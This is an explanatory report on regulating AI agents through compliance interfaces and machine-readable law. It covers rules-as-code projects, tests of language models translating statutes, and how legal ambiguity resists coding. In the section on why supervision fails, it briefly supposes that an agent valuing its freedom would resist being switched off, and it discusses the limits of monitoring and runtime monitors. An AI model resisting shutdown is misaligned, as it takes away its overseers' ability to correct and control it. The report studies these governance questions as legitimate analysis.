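# Regulating AI agents through machine-readable rules and real-time compliance interfaces

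## What it means to regulate an agent through an interface

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task by choosing and taking actions themselves. To regulate them through a compliance interface, a regulator would use direct connections between computers to publish its rules in a form that software can process, collect data from the agents or the companies that run them, and send binding instructions. Regulators already use parts of this method with shared scooters and driverless cars, but for general-purpose AI agents it remains a proposal.

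A language model on its own only produces text. An agent built on one takes a goal, makes a plan and acts through outside tools such as search engines and spreadsheets, as the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents*. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries and book flights.

Many agents use an application programming interface (API) instead of a browser. An API is a defined way for one computer system to request data from another or send it instructions. A program that sends a correctly structured request gets back either an answer in a known structure or an error. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a model that has no access to the current temperature in Atlanta. The developer adds a description of a weather tool to the model's prompt,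 where the user doesn't see it. The description says that the tool needs a place and a unit. The model writes a request in that format, and the surrounding software intercepts it, calls the weather service and puts the result into the reply. With a shop's ordering API in place of the weather service, the same mechanism can charge a credit card and have a box shipped from a warehouse. For Desai and Riedl, the ability to call APIs is what makes a model "agentic".

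A compliance interface is an API with a regulator at one end and usually an operator at the other. The operator is the company or person that runs the vehicles or agents and is responsible for them. The regulator uses the interface to publish rules to regulated systems, receive or request data from them, or send them instructions.

### Rules that software can read and rules it can apply

Suppose a city wants no more than ten delivery robots in its market square at once. A by-law states that limit in a sentence written for people. The limit becomes a machine-readable rule when the city publishes it as structured data that software can parse: a type of vehicle, a boundary given as map coordinates, the number ten, and the hours in force. A robot's software can then read the number without anyone retyping it, but the data contain no procedure for deciding whether the square is over the limit.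 A machine-executable rule includes that procedure, so software can supply the facts, in this case the robots' positions, and get back a result such as "two over".

Turning a written rule into a procedure forces choices that the rule left open, such as whether a broken-down robot counts toward a cap. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) had to settle the same question for shared vehicles in its guidelines for operators. A vehicle counts against the cap whether its status is available, unavailable, reserved or on a trip, so one that is out of service still counts until the operator collects it and reports the collection.

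The limit of ten is a rule in the narrow legal sense because its content is fixed in advance, like that of a 30 km/h speed limit. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care" or "do not crowd the square", leaves its content to judgement in each case. An interface can easily convey a limit of ten, but it can hardly convey what "do not crowd the square" requires.

### Five steps in one square

The proposed system has five steps: the regulator publishes a rule, the agent or its operator reports, the regulator queries, the regulator instructs, and someone verifies. As an example, suppose two companies, A and B, run robots in the square.

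The city publishes the structured record with a version number and a start time. The companies' software fetches it and loads it into the system that plans the robots' routes. The city needs only an acknowledgement in return.

Each operator's software reports to the city whenever one of its robots enters or leaves the square. The report gives the robot's identifier, the type of event, the place and the time, and the software receives a receipt or an error message in return. By half past twelve the city has reports of six robots from A and six from B. Each company is well inside the limit by its own count, and only the city can work out the total, because neither company can see the other's robots.

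The city uses a **query** to check where the robots are now, because earlier reports may be out of date. A robot that lost its connection while leaving the square, for example, may still appear to be there. The city asks both companies for the identifier and position of every robot inside the boundary at that moment, and the two lists it receives confirm that there are twelve.

**Instruct.** The city orders B, whose robots arrived last, to withdraw two of them by 12:40 and send no more in until the count falls. B's software sends back an acceptance, or a refusal with a reason such as a jammed wheel, and later a notice that the robots have left. Unlike the published rule, which applied to everyone, this order has one addressee and a deadline. The city needs legal power to issue it. Emergency geofencing, in which an authority orders driverless cars out of an area marked on a digital map, is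 another example of this step.

**Verify.** So far, every message from the square has come from the operators' software. If B's system is faulty, or B is lying, the record can show no violations while fourteen robots block the fountain. Someone has to compare the record with evidence that B does not control, such as a camera count or an inspector in the square. For software agents, the nearest equivalent is a runtime monitor, a program that checks each action a running system takes against rules and can allow, block or report it.

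The example is partly real. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices Version 1.0 Permit Application* allows an operator at most 75 robots per neighborhood and requires it to use the Mobility Data Specification, a set of APIs, begun in Los Angeles, through which cities and vehicle operators exchange trip data and rules. But under the permit, the city still gives its orders to people. The operator must name a contact whom the city can reach 24 hours a day, and if the city terminates the permit, the company has ten business days to remove its fleet from the streets. This process is too slow to deal with a crowded square at lunchtime. A compliance interface is meant to get the city's orders to the robots as quickly as the city receives their data.

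### Why ordinary supervision might fail

The case for the interface starts from the fact that no inspectorate can follow a very large number of software agents, each taking several actions a second. Kolt argues that monitoring and enforcement, two of the usual ways to control agents, may not work well on artificial ones.

Monitoring becomes expensive when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale. Some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge even for someone who sees all of it, and agents may take actions that no observer would have thought to look for. Kolt, drawing on other legal scholars, notes that human oversight is circular because it relies on people to catch the errors of systems built to outperform them. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they are prone to the same faults. Monitoring also only detects problems and does not stop them.

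Enforcement is also a problem, because the law controls human agents through dismissal, punishment and loss of reputation, and software does not by default value money, liberty or its good name. Engineers could try to build in such motives, but an agent that cared about its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Switching an agent off may also be very costly for a business that depends on it.

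Kolt writes mainly about the person who gives an agent a task. A public authority is probably worse placed than that person, since it has more agents to watch and less access to each. The European Union's AI Office, which shares enforcement of the EU's AI Act with national authorities, had about 125 staff in late 2025, and only two of its six units deal with the rules that cover agents (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

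Kolt also gives the best reason to think an interface could help. Unlike human agents, AI agents can automatically keep detailed records of what they do. If those records exist anyway, a regulator's software can read them about as fast as the agent writes them. That would deal with the cost of monitoring, but not with the complaint that monitoring prevents nothing, since reports and queries are themselves forms of monitoring. Prevention would therefore depend on the instructions sent through the interface, and these face an old difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an emergency stop works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe state to return to. A delivery robot can pull over to the kerb, but an agent that has already sent the emails and paid the supplier has no comparable safe state.

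### The case for leaving it to existing law

Desai and Riedl take the opposite approach, arguing that the technical and legal arrangements that already surround software, together with continuing work on training models to behave, can handle AI agents. They imagine a historian, Marla, who asks an agent to buy any references it can find on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent orders a rare book that a pricing war between two sellers' algorithms has driven up to $24 million. The card company's API refuses the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit, and the agent reports that it tried and failed. No regulator had to act, because the shop and the bank each had their own reasons to check. They could also stop accepting requests from an agent company's agents if the company caused too many returns and disputed payments.

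In a footnote, Desai and Riedl criticize Kolt for embracing technical options for monitoring agents and then denying that monitoring can be done. They take this confusion as evidence that it can. The criticism is a little unfair, since Kolt objects mostly to the cost and to relying on human overseers alone. The sceptics have the stronger point on enforcement. Fines can deter the company running a program but not the program itself, and Kolt also ends by recommending liability for the people and firms involved. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) likewise argues for relying on human accountability and existing legal standards. It also proposes a "traffic light" scheme that authorizes tasks in stages according to risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

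The safeguards in Marla's story work because someone in the transaction stands to lose money from the mistake. In the market square, no one in the transaction does. The customer gets lunch, the restaurant gets paid, and the bank clears the payment, while the harm falls on pedestrians who were never party to the deal. Public regulation exists to address harms of this kind, which a bank's credit check will not catch.

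Existing law also depends on having a person to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that for two millennia the law has dealt with nonhuman entities, from Roman associations to corporations and rivers, through human officeholders who can be located, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Some AI agents act with no identifiable human in that position. This is a problem for Desai and Riedl, and equally for the interface, which also requires someone to receive the order.

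### Developer, operator or running agent

The law can regulate the developer that trained the underlying model, the operator that deployed the agent, or the running agent itself. The EU's AI Act divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on them, and "deployers", who are roughly the operators. California and New York have passed laws that impose heavier duties on large developers.

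One advantage of regulating the developer is that large developers are few and easy to find. But much of an agent's risk depends on the tools and permissions it later receives, which the developer may know nothing about. The operator knows about these but often lacks information about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". They also find a gap in the Act's treatment of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, but the deployer, who is closest to what the system does, has no clear duty to put those oversight measures into practice.

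In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose regulating the running agent. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents and have developers design them to refuse illegal actions, even when a user orders them. They also question whether law must be translated into code, which is a premise of the interface idea. They argue that scholars assumed this because earlier AI systems could not handle ordinary legal language, but current models can. If they are right, a regulator might publish some rules to agents as plain text, though it would still need the other four steps to learn whether the agents had complied.

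A compliance interface normally communicates with the agent's operator by sending messages to the operator's servers. It reaches the running agent only when an instruction affects the agent's behavior without a person having to act on it.

### What vehicles can and cannot show

Scooter and driverless-car systems serve as evidence because regulators have used such interfaces there with real companies. In Bergen, Norway, several scooter companies put more than 6,000 vehicles on the streets within a short time. The city turned to digital tools to manage them and has since extended the approach to taxis, car sharing and delivery robots, with pilots under way, according to POLIS (2026), a European network for urban transport.

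Existing designs for AI agents cover parts of such a system, but most don't include a regulator. Greenwood and Stern's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* proposes that online platforms publish their terms of service through APIs and notify agents of every change, so that an agent can check the terms before each transaction, but those terms are private contracts. *Think Before You Act* (2026) puts an agent's rules and a searchable log of its decisions behind a single interface, and lets the agent's operators, rather than a regulator, change the rules without redeploying it. *Policy Cards* (2025) comes closer to including a regulator, with a machine-readable file of rules and evidence requirements that regulators and auditors could use to check an agent before and while it runs.

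Publishing a rule does not ensure that agents follow it. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. A 2025 survey of 30 deployed agents, cited in *Anumati* (2026), found only 6 that explicitly stated that their crawlers respect the file. Another 16 gave no clear statement, though they may still respect it. A scooter company that ignores a city's data feed risks losing its permit, but software agents usually operate without permits and so don't face that penalty.

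A software agent also has no fixed location. A delivery robot is a single object in one place, with a serial number and a company that applied to run it, and the city mostly needs to know about position, number and time. A software agent can exist in any number of copies and create other agents to help it, so even a cap of ten would first require a definition of "one agent". Hadfield (2026) says governments still have to build legal infrastructure, including registration and identification of autonomous agents.

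An agent's behavior is also harder to certify in advance because, as *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out, the same agent can comply with the law in one conversation and break it in another, with no change to its code, prompt or underlying model. Much of what an agent does is in words, which coded rules can't check as directly as the coordinate and time of a robot crossing a boundary. If an agent on a clinic's help line reveals too much about another patient, someone has to work out what kind of disclosure it made before any coded rule can apply.

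## How legislation is turned into code

Computer scientists were turning statutes into programs in the early 1980s. Several governments now do this under the name "rules as code", in which they produce an official machine-readable version of government rules alongside the text. Most of the law they have encoded concerns taxes, benefits and permits.

### A permit rule, step by step

Suppose the town with the crowded market square has this by-law:

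> 4(1) An operator must hold a permit for any delivery robot it runs on a footway.
>
> (2) Subsection (1) does not apply to a robot that weighs 25 kg or less and is carrying only medicines.

The first step is to choose a provision. This one is a good candidate because it depends on facts that a computer can receive as numbers or yes-or-no answers. A section that banned robots from "causing a nuisance" would be a poor candidate.

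The team then lists every concept in the rule and looks for its definition. Highways law probably defines "footway", and pharmacy law probably defines "medicines". But the by-law doesn't define "weighs", and a robot that weighs 22 kg empty may weigh 27 kg with a full load. Suppose the town's lawyers decide to use the loaded weight, because a heavier robot would hit a person harder, and record this as note A.

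Next come the conditions and the exception, with each line linked to its legal source:

```
permit_needed is TRUE                    [s. 4(1)]
    if the robot is on a footway         [s. 4(1)]
    and medicine_exception is not TRUE   [s. 4(2)]

medicine_exception is TRUE               [s. 4(2)]
    if loaded weight <= 25 kg            [s. 4(2), note A]
    and the cargo is medicines only      [s. 4(2)]
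```

A pharmacy sends out a robot that weighs 22 kg loaded and carries only prescriptions. Both conditions of the exception hold, so `medicine_exception` is true, `permit_needed` is false, and the robot can go. The next day the same robot takes a bulk order of medicines to a care home and weighs 31 kg loaded. The weight condition fails, so the exception does not apply and the pharmacy needs a permit.

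If the robot's scale is broken and no weight arrives, the program cannot prove that the exception applies, so it treats the exception as false and returns "permit needed". Programmers call this negation as failure, which means treating whatever the program cannot prove as false. This default is sensible and cautious here, but not in every case.

Testers run the program on cases whose answers are already known, especially awkward ones, such as a robot of exactly 25 kg or a pharmacy bag that also contains shampoo. If possible, someone other than the coder should write the expected answers. People who code the same law often read it differently, so a coder who also writes the answers only tests whether the program matches their own reading.

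The town can then publish the program through an API. An operator's software sends the weight, the cargo and the date, and receives a result along with the sections of the legislation it is based on.

The last step, updating, is hard because an old rule can still apply to some robots after a new one takes effect. Say the town lowers the limit to 20 kg in 2028 but lets robots already in service keep the old limit until the end of 2029. If a programmer just changes 25 to 20, the program will require a permit for the pharmacy's 22 kg robot almost two years too early. The program has to keep both versions of the rule and choose between them based on the date of the trip and when the robot entered service.

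Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured how much a clause of this kind can matter. South Korea changed its definition of a small or medium enterprise in 2015, and a clause at the end of the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The clause never became part of the main text, so a coder who read only the definition would miss it. Bae coded the definition and compared the results with the status listed companies stated in their annual reports, covering 10,901 company-years. Adding the transitional clause raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. In a smaller comparison using US income tax, applying the previous year's law changed the tax due by 1% or more on half of the returns.

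### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes one of the first serious attempts to code a whole statute. Starting in the summer of 1983, the researchers translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and of rules in the form "A if B and C". Prolog works backwards from a question to the conditions that would answer it. In the paper's example, a user asks whether Peter, born in May 1983, was a British citizen the following January. The program finds a rule that would make Peter a citizen if one of his parents was a citizen or had settled in the country, so it prompts the user for the father's name. The user can type "why" to see the rule behind the question.

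The team that turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into code chose it partly because it was new and no court had yet interpreted it. Even so, they had to proceed by trial and error. Their first version of section 1(1) concluded only that someone "is a British citizen". Section 1(3), however, applies to people who did not become citizens under the earlier subsections, so the conclusion had to include a date and a section number. Section 47 required a larger change. It allows a child born outside marriage to become legitimate if the parents later marry, so a man could legally become a child's father years after the birth, and the team had to change every rule that mentioned a parent.

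Negation as failure, which treats a claim as false if it cannot be proved, suited most exceptions but caused difficulty with abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either of them qualified, so it concludes that neither did and denies the baby citizenship, the opposite of what Parliament intended. The team solved this by having the program put the question to the user directly. They also noticed that the drafters had not provided for parents who turn up later and prove not to qualify.

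The program left vague phrases such as "good character" undefined. It gave a conditional answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and left a person to judge whether he met the condition.

Sergot and colleagues never meant the program to be a working system. They tried it on only a limited number of cases, and nobody used it to decide a real application. In January 1984 they demonstrated it to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act, and they came to think that coding a law could help people write it as well as apply it.

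### New Zealand, France and the pilots that followed

New Zealand's government took up the drafting idea in 2018. Its Better Rules team coined the phrase "rules as code", according to *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020). The team brought together legislative drafters, policy specialists, service designers and software developers, who spent three weeks trying to code two existing laws. These were the Rates Rebate Act, which reduces property taxes for people on low incomes, and the Holidays Act, which governs paid leave. They started with decision trees, plain statements of the rules and a shared model of the concepts, from which they could write either English or code.

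This work produced two public tools, according to the OECD's summary of the paper. One helped parents and carers find out what financial support they could get, and the other helped low-income ratepayers calculate and claim a rebate. The team's main finding was that coding legislation is technically possible but difficult when the law was written without code in mind. They proposed that drafters and programmers work together from the start, which would be a bigger change to government than hiring a few programmers afterwards.

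OpenFisca, an open-source platform, represents existing French tax and benefit rules as code. The French government has used coded rules in Mes Aides, a service that checks eligibility for benefits, and in LexImpact, which estimates the effects of proposed changes to the law.

The computer scientists Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed the programming language Catala for legislation. It addresses two of the difficulties in the by-law example. A coder writes each piece of code next to the passage of law it implements, so that a lawyer can check one against the other. The coder can also state a general rule first and then add its exceptions, as statutes usually do.

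French family benefits provided an early test, though accounts of the result differ. Bae reports that the Catala version matched the official benefits simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, while *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a bug in the family benefits fund's own software. In both accounts, coding the law a second time uncovered a mistake that users of an existing program had missed. Mlang, a related French tool, works on the tax administration's own income-tax program and passed all 476 usable test cases that the administration's lawyers had written for 2018.

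In 2020 New South Wales released a machine-readable version of a new regulation on community gaming, such as charity raffles and bingo. Its government called this an Australian first. The code was meant to help organisers find out which requirements applied to them. Canada's work has been more experimental. For example, Morris encoded Canadian policy proposals as logic programs in 2020.

### What is still running in 2026

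The Netherlands has the clearest case of everyday use. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) examines 95 coded decision models behind the Omgevingsloket, the government portal where people and businesses check whether they need a permit for a building project or another activity that affects the environment. One model determines whether someone planning a wind turbine has to notify the authorities. The duty applies if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than two metres across, does not belong to a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea. The models average 66 rules each, but about 90% of the rules test only one condition. Much of the law that governments have turned into code for daily use is long but logically simple.

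Elsewhere, the record is mixed. News.at's *Law as Code* (2026), an Austrian news report from October, reports that New Zealand still uses the approach for SmartStart, a platform where parents arrange family benefits, and that OpenFisca still represents French tax and social law. It also lists pilot or research projects in New South Wales, Canada and Singapore. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the French public finance administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law, but most rules-as-code work has not got beyond pilots. From 2022 to 2024, Austria tested applying part of an EU regulation automatically, and the OECD's register of AI projects now lists that work as inactive.

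Nearly all these systems calculate what someone is entitled to or obliged to do. A person types in the facts, reads the answer and decides what to do. An AI agent that had to obey a coded rule would need to gather the facts itself, run the check before acting, and stop if the check failed. The rules-as-code projects don't attempt this. A project by the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England came a little closer by exploring how to modernise the reports that financial firms send to regulators. England's digital traffic orders, which publish road restrictions as data, come closer still.

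Newer projects are more ambitious. The Datatech Times' *OpenAI and Abu Dhabi launch machine-readable government platform* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi has deployed a compliance system, built with OpenAI, that converts government policy into machine-readable rules. The article is based on the company's announcement, so it is weak evidence of how well the system works.

### The case for an official version

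Banks, payroll companies and public agencies already turn law into software. Each reads the same text and writes its own program, which duplicates work and leads to different mistakes. Mohun and Roberts argue that the government is best placed to do this work once. It would write an official coded version of a rule along with the text, then publish the code through an API or a software library. Companies would spend less on interpretation and apply the rule more consistently, and policymakers could test a rule on sample cases before passing it.

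In 2020, Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that used the approach on a large scale. They also left open what legal status the code would have, who would manage its versions, and how anyone would find and correct errors in it. These gaps are serious because an error in the official version spreads to everyone who relies on it, while an error in one company's program affects that company's customers.

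The OECD returned to the subject in July 2026 with a public consultation on "Law as Code". It defines the term more narrowly than rules as code, as a machine-executable version of law already in force that the state authorises and provides as shared digital infrastructure, much as it provides an official statute book. Courts, agencies, companies and AI systems could all use the same version. The legal text would remain the binding source, and the code would neither change the law nor decide individual cases.

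The consultation also calls for code to show which parts of a law require judgement. Suppose the robot by-law had a third subsection that let an officer waive the permit for a robot that "poses no danger to pedestrians". A programmer might reduce that test to a top speed of 6 km/h. Under the OECD's approach, the program would instead return "an officer must decide", so an operator would know that the law had not settled the matter.

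If the legislative text remains binding, it prevails over the code in court. But a company that breaks the law by following the official code in good faith isn't protected unless the legislature adds a rule to protect it. The text's priority may also matter less in practice. Diver points out in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that people may treat a benefits calculator's answer as legally accurate even when it is wrong. Someone who is wrongly told that they don't qualify will probably never apply, so no court will compare the code with the text.

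The consultation began as an initiative of SPRIND, a German government agency that funds breakthrough innovation. SPRIND's *Law as Code* gives a more urgent reason for the project: if the state does not supply an authoritative digital version of its law, AI systems will in effect decide how the law applies. This partly answers O'Keefe et al., who doubt that law needs translating for AI models that can already read it. Even if models can read a by-law, two of them may interpret it differently, and someone must then decide which interpretation is authoritative.

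SPRIND describes three phases: mapping existing projects, agreeing on common principles, and creating a shared reference framework. No outcome appears to have been published by early December 2026. Austria's parliament has taken up the idea cautiously. A resolution that was due for a vote on 15 October asks the government to report on which areas of law might suit coding and to propose pilots, but sets no deadline. It keeps the legal text binding and reserves discretionary decisions for people. The committee had rejected a Green proposal for a full strategy with a timetable and a budget.

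### Can language models do the translating?

Coding law by hand is slow, and the OECD suggests that AI may make it possible to convert law into code and maintain it on a scale that was previously impractical. The Dutch permit portal is a good place to test this, because experts have already written its programs and anyone can compare an AI's version with theirs.

Graus gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the legal articles behind each of the 95 decision models and had it write its own version of the model. GPT-5.1 made five attempts at each one under each of four conditions, for 1,900 attempts in total. In some conditions it was given only the law and one worked example from elsewhere in the portal. In others it was also given the list of inputs and outputs that the experts had used, or labels marking who does what in each sentence.

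The list of inputs and outputs helped most, making the structure of the generated models 37–54% more similar to the experts' versions. In terms of the by-law, the AI did better when people had already listed the concepts. Structural similarity was a poor predictor of correctness, though. One generated model, on wind-turbine noise, had much the same structure as the official one but gave the same result in only 30% of cases. Another, on alarm systems, gave the right answer every time using two decision steps, where the experts had used nine.

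To measure correctness, Graus ran 58 of the models on every possible combination of inputs, a total of 13,080 cases. When the AI was given the inputs and outputs, its versions agreed with the official ones in 51% of cases on average, or 53% when it was also given the sentence labels. Agreement was about 60% for models that check whether an application is complete and 40–43% for models that decide which legal regime applies. Some of that gap comes from the official models, because 17 of the 24 in the weaker group contained a placeholder that was always false. Without those 17, agreement rose to 57%.

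Results also varied widely between attempts. The best of the five attempts matched the official version completely for 19 of the 58 models, and in at least 90% of cases for half of them. But a government could not identify the best attempt unless it already had correct answers to compare it with.

These figures probably understate what AI can do now. Graus switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and the test gave rare combinations of facts the same weight as common ones. But the portal's rules are mostly chains of simple conditions, and the AI had part of the work done for it. Graus concludes that experts still have to check the results.

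Other tests report better numbers because they use easier measures. *Closing the Loop* reports that when Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger had GPT-4.1 translate French tax law into Catala, 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid, but valid code can still calculate the wrong tax. In a study by Janatian and colleagues, evaluators judged 60% of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation to be as good as or better than human ones, but the study did not compare results exhaustively, as Graus did. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) suggests progress. OpenAI's o3 did best when it translated tax rules and the facts of a case into a logic program without any examples to copy, while smaller models solved no more than a handful of cases this way.

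Bae criticizes most such tests because the person who grades the AI's code has usually read the same law and written the answers, so a program can score well by sharing the grader's misreading. Bae had four language models write rules for Korean company status and graded the rules against both Bae's own coded version and the companies' disclosures. In a comparison planned in advance, no method of choosing which law to give the models worked better across all four. In a more exploratory analysis, giving a model the right provisions helped less when its rules were graded against the disclosures than against Bae's version, although part of that difference follows from how the test was built.

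Bae's reading also needed checking, because it was unclear whether companies that lost their protected status in March 2018 could then claim a further three-year grace period. Bae thought they could not. The two readings gave different results in 189 company-years, and the companies' disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of these and the other reading in 59. This supports Bae's view, but companies can be wrong about their own legal status, so the disclosures are independent evidence of practice and don't prove which reading is correct.

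Updating may be the hardest part to hand over to AI. Bae cites a study in which nine language models leaned strongly towards the newer law when tested on almost 52,000 Chinese civil judgments from around the time the country's Civil Code took effect. In another study, models asked to work a single amendment into a German statute got the new text exactly right only half the time. If a town used such a system to update its robot by-law, the system might omit the transitional clause and apply the 20 kg limit from the first day.

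*Machina Pauliana* (2026) instead uses a language model only to supply the inputs to a rule that people wrote by hand in Catala. The rule comes from Dutch insolvency law and allows certain transactions to be undone when they harm a bankrupt debtor's creditors. The model assesses the vaguer inputs by comparing the facts with earlier court judgments. People therefore control the structure of the rule, but the result still depends on whether the model interprets the facts and the case law correctly.

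## What happens to ambiguous law when it is coded

A coder who reaches an unclear phrase in a law can either decide what it means or have the program stop and ask someone. Coders seldom face that choice with the Dutch permit portal, because most of its rules test a single condition, such as the width of a rotor. They face it constantly when coding rules about how to behave, and a regulator would want to send many such rules to robots and AI agents.

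### Why legal language resists code

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example of an ambiguous rule in 1958, a ban on vehicles in a public park. The ban plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general words "open texture". Careful drafting cannot remove the borderline cases, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully settled what they want until an unexpected case comes up. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than drivers' convenience, but not whether it matters more than a child's fun in an electric toy car, so whoever applies the rule to the toy has to decide.

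A delivery robot at the park gate raises the same problem. Software can check its weight, wheels and motor, but these checks can't settle whether it is a "vehicle", because the answer depends partly on what the park is for.

Lon Fuller, Hart's main opponent in this debate, argued that a rule can give the wrong result even when its words clearly apply. Suppose veterans want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but few people would think the ban should stop them. A program with a perfect definition of "vehicle" would still wrongly prohibit the memorial.

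The memorial is one of the law's many unwritten exceptions. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti et al., 2015) gives the example of a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital and may have a defence of necessity. A police officer or a judge can recognise the emergency when it happens, but a programmer has to anticipate it and find a sensor that can detect it.

Coding a law can turn an open list into a closed one. Australia's Copyright Act lists matters to consider when deciding whether one person authorised another's infringement, such as whether the first person had the power to prevent it. The Act uses the word "include" to introduce the list, so a program that checks only the listed matters could miss others that are relevant.

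Provisions can also conflict. Suppose one by-law tells a robot to stop when a pedestrian is within a metre, and another forbids it to stop on a tram crossing. Defeasible Deontic Logic, a formal language for obligations and exceptions, would represent them roughly like this:

```
r1: pedestrian within 1 m   =>  must stop
r2: on the tram crossing    =>  must not stop
```

When a pedestrian steps in front of a robot on the crossing, both rules apply and the logic reaches no conclusion. The coder can fix this by adding `r1 > r2`, which means the first rule defeats the second. If the by-laws don't rank the two duties, the coder who adds this line is making a legal decision.

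Discretion is easy to miss because the law often doesn't mention it. Most American police officers let drivers go 5–10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). A coder who works only from the statute will leave that tolerance out.

### Choosing a number for "reasonable"

Suppose the town's by-law says that a delivery robot must not exceed "a reasonable speed for the conditions". A programmer might start with stopping distance. If a robot travels at speed *v*, its brakes respond after *t* seconds, and they then slow it at a rate *a*, it needs this distance to stop:

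*d = vt + v²/2a*

Suppose the brakes take half a second to respond and then, on wet paving, slow the robot by one metre per second every second. If the programmer requires the robot to be able to stop within 1 metre, the highest lawful speed in the rain is 3.6 km/h. If the programmer allows 1.5 metres, it is about 4.7 km/h. A robot travelling at 4 km/h in the rain therefore breaks the law in the first version but not in the second.

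The formula can't determine what stopping distance the law should require, although it looks objective. That depends on how much risk pedestrians should bear for quicker deliveries, and the council never gave a figure. The programmer's figure is also the same whether the square is full of toddlers or it is three in the morning, whereas a court asked whether 4 km/h was reasonable would want to know who was there.

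Writing 4 km/h into the by-law would help the council avoid this, but even a fixed number leaves room for interpretation.

### One speed limit and 52 programs

Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit, chosen because it seemed simple. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. Each had two weeks to write a program, without collaborating, that counted violations and issued mock tickets. They used speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a dataset of speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand.

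One group of programmers had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. The researchers also prepared a detailed written specification, checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer, to see what happened when programmers had more guidance.

Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, reports that the letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets for a 66-minute drive, or about one every eight seconds, while the intent-of-the-law group issued one. The driver rarely exceeded the limit and never by more than 10 mph. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, across all the programs, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

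Much of this spread arose because the speed limit doesn't define what counts as one offence. A police officer with a speed gun usually measures a car once, but the Prius recorded its speed continuously, so a driver who stayed slightly over the limit for a minute produced a long series of readings. A programmer could treat each reading as an offence or combine them into one. Someone also had to decide whether a longer violation should bring a heavier penalty, and whether a driver who briefly dropped below the limit had committed one offence or two. Hills caused further trouble, because the car sometimes exceeded the limit even with cruise control set exactly to that speed.

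The gap between 498 tickets and one overstates how much programmers disagree by accident, because the two groups had different instructions. The students also had no legal training, and a real ticketing system would probably go through more review. But a police department could reasonably give either instruction, and both groups were enforcing the same speed limit on the same drive. Shay and colleagues recommended that legislatures or police forces write a software specification and test the programs rigorously. A specification would make the programs more alike, but whoever wrote it would be choosing how many tickets a driver gets.

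When the researchers asked the students whether they would want their own systems to monitor their driving, most said no.

### Three coders and one Copyright Act

Coders with legal training still have to make these choices. In late 2020, Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley had three legally trained research assistants independently code parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The three had already worked together on a larger coding project. They used Turnip, a programming language based on Defeasible Deontic Logic, and had up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks.

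In the first week, the coders could not talk to each other while they coded the exceptions that let people use copyright material fairly for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting, where they agreed on names and definitions for the key terms, called "atoms" in Turnip. They then worked separately on different sections, on what copyright protects and what infringes it.

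The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of items two coders had in common by the average number each had written. If one coder wrote 20 terms, another wrote 30, and five were the same, their similarity would be 5 divided by 25, or 20%. The researchers did this separately for terms and for complete rules, both before and after standardizing spelling, tense and formatting.

| Average similarity | Week 1, separate work | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
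|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

In the first week, no two coders wrote a single identical rule. The measure compares wording and structure, not legal results, so two programs could score 0% and still give the same answer in every case. For example, one coder handled the phrase "other than a computer program" with a "not" inside a single rule, while another wrote a general rule and then exceptions that overrode it. Both versions were valid, but the measure counted them as different.

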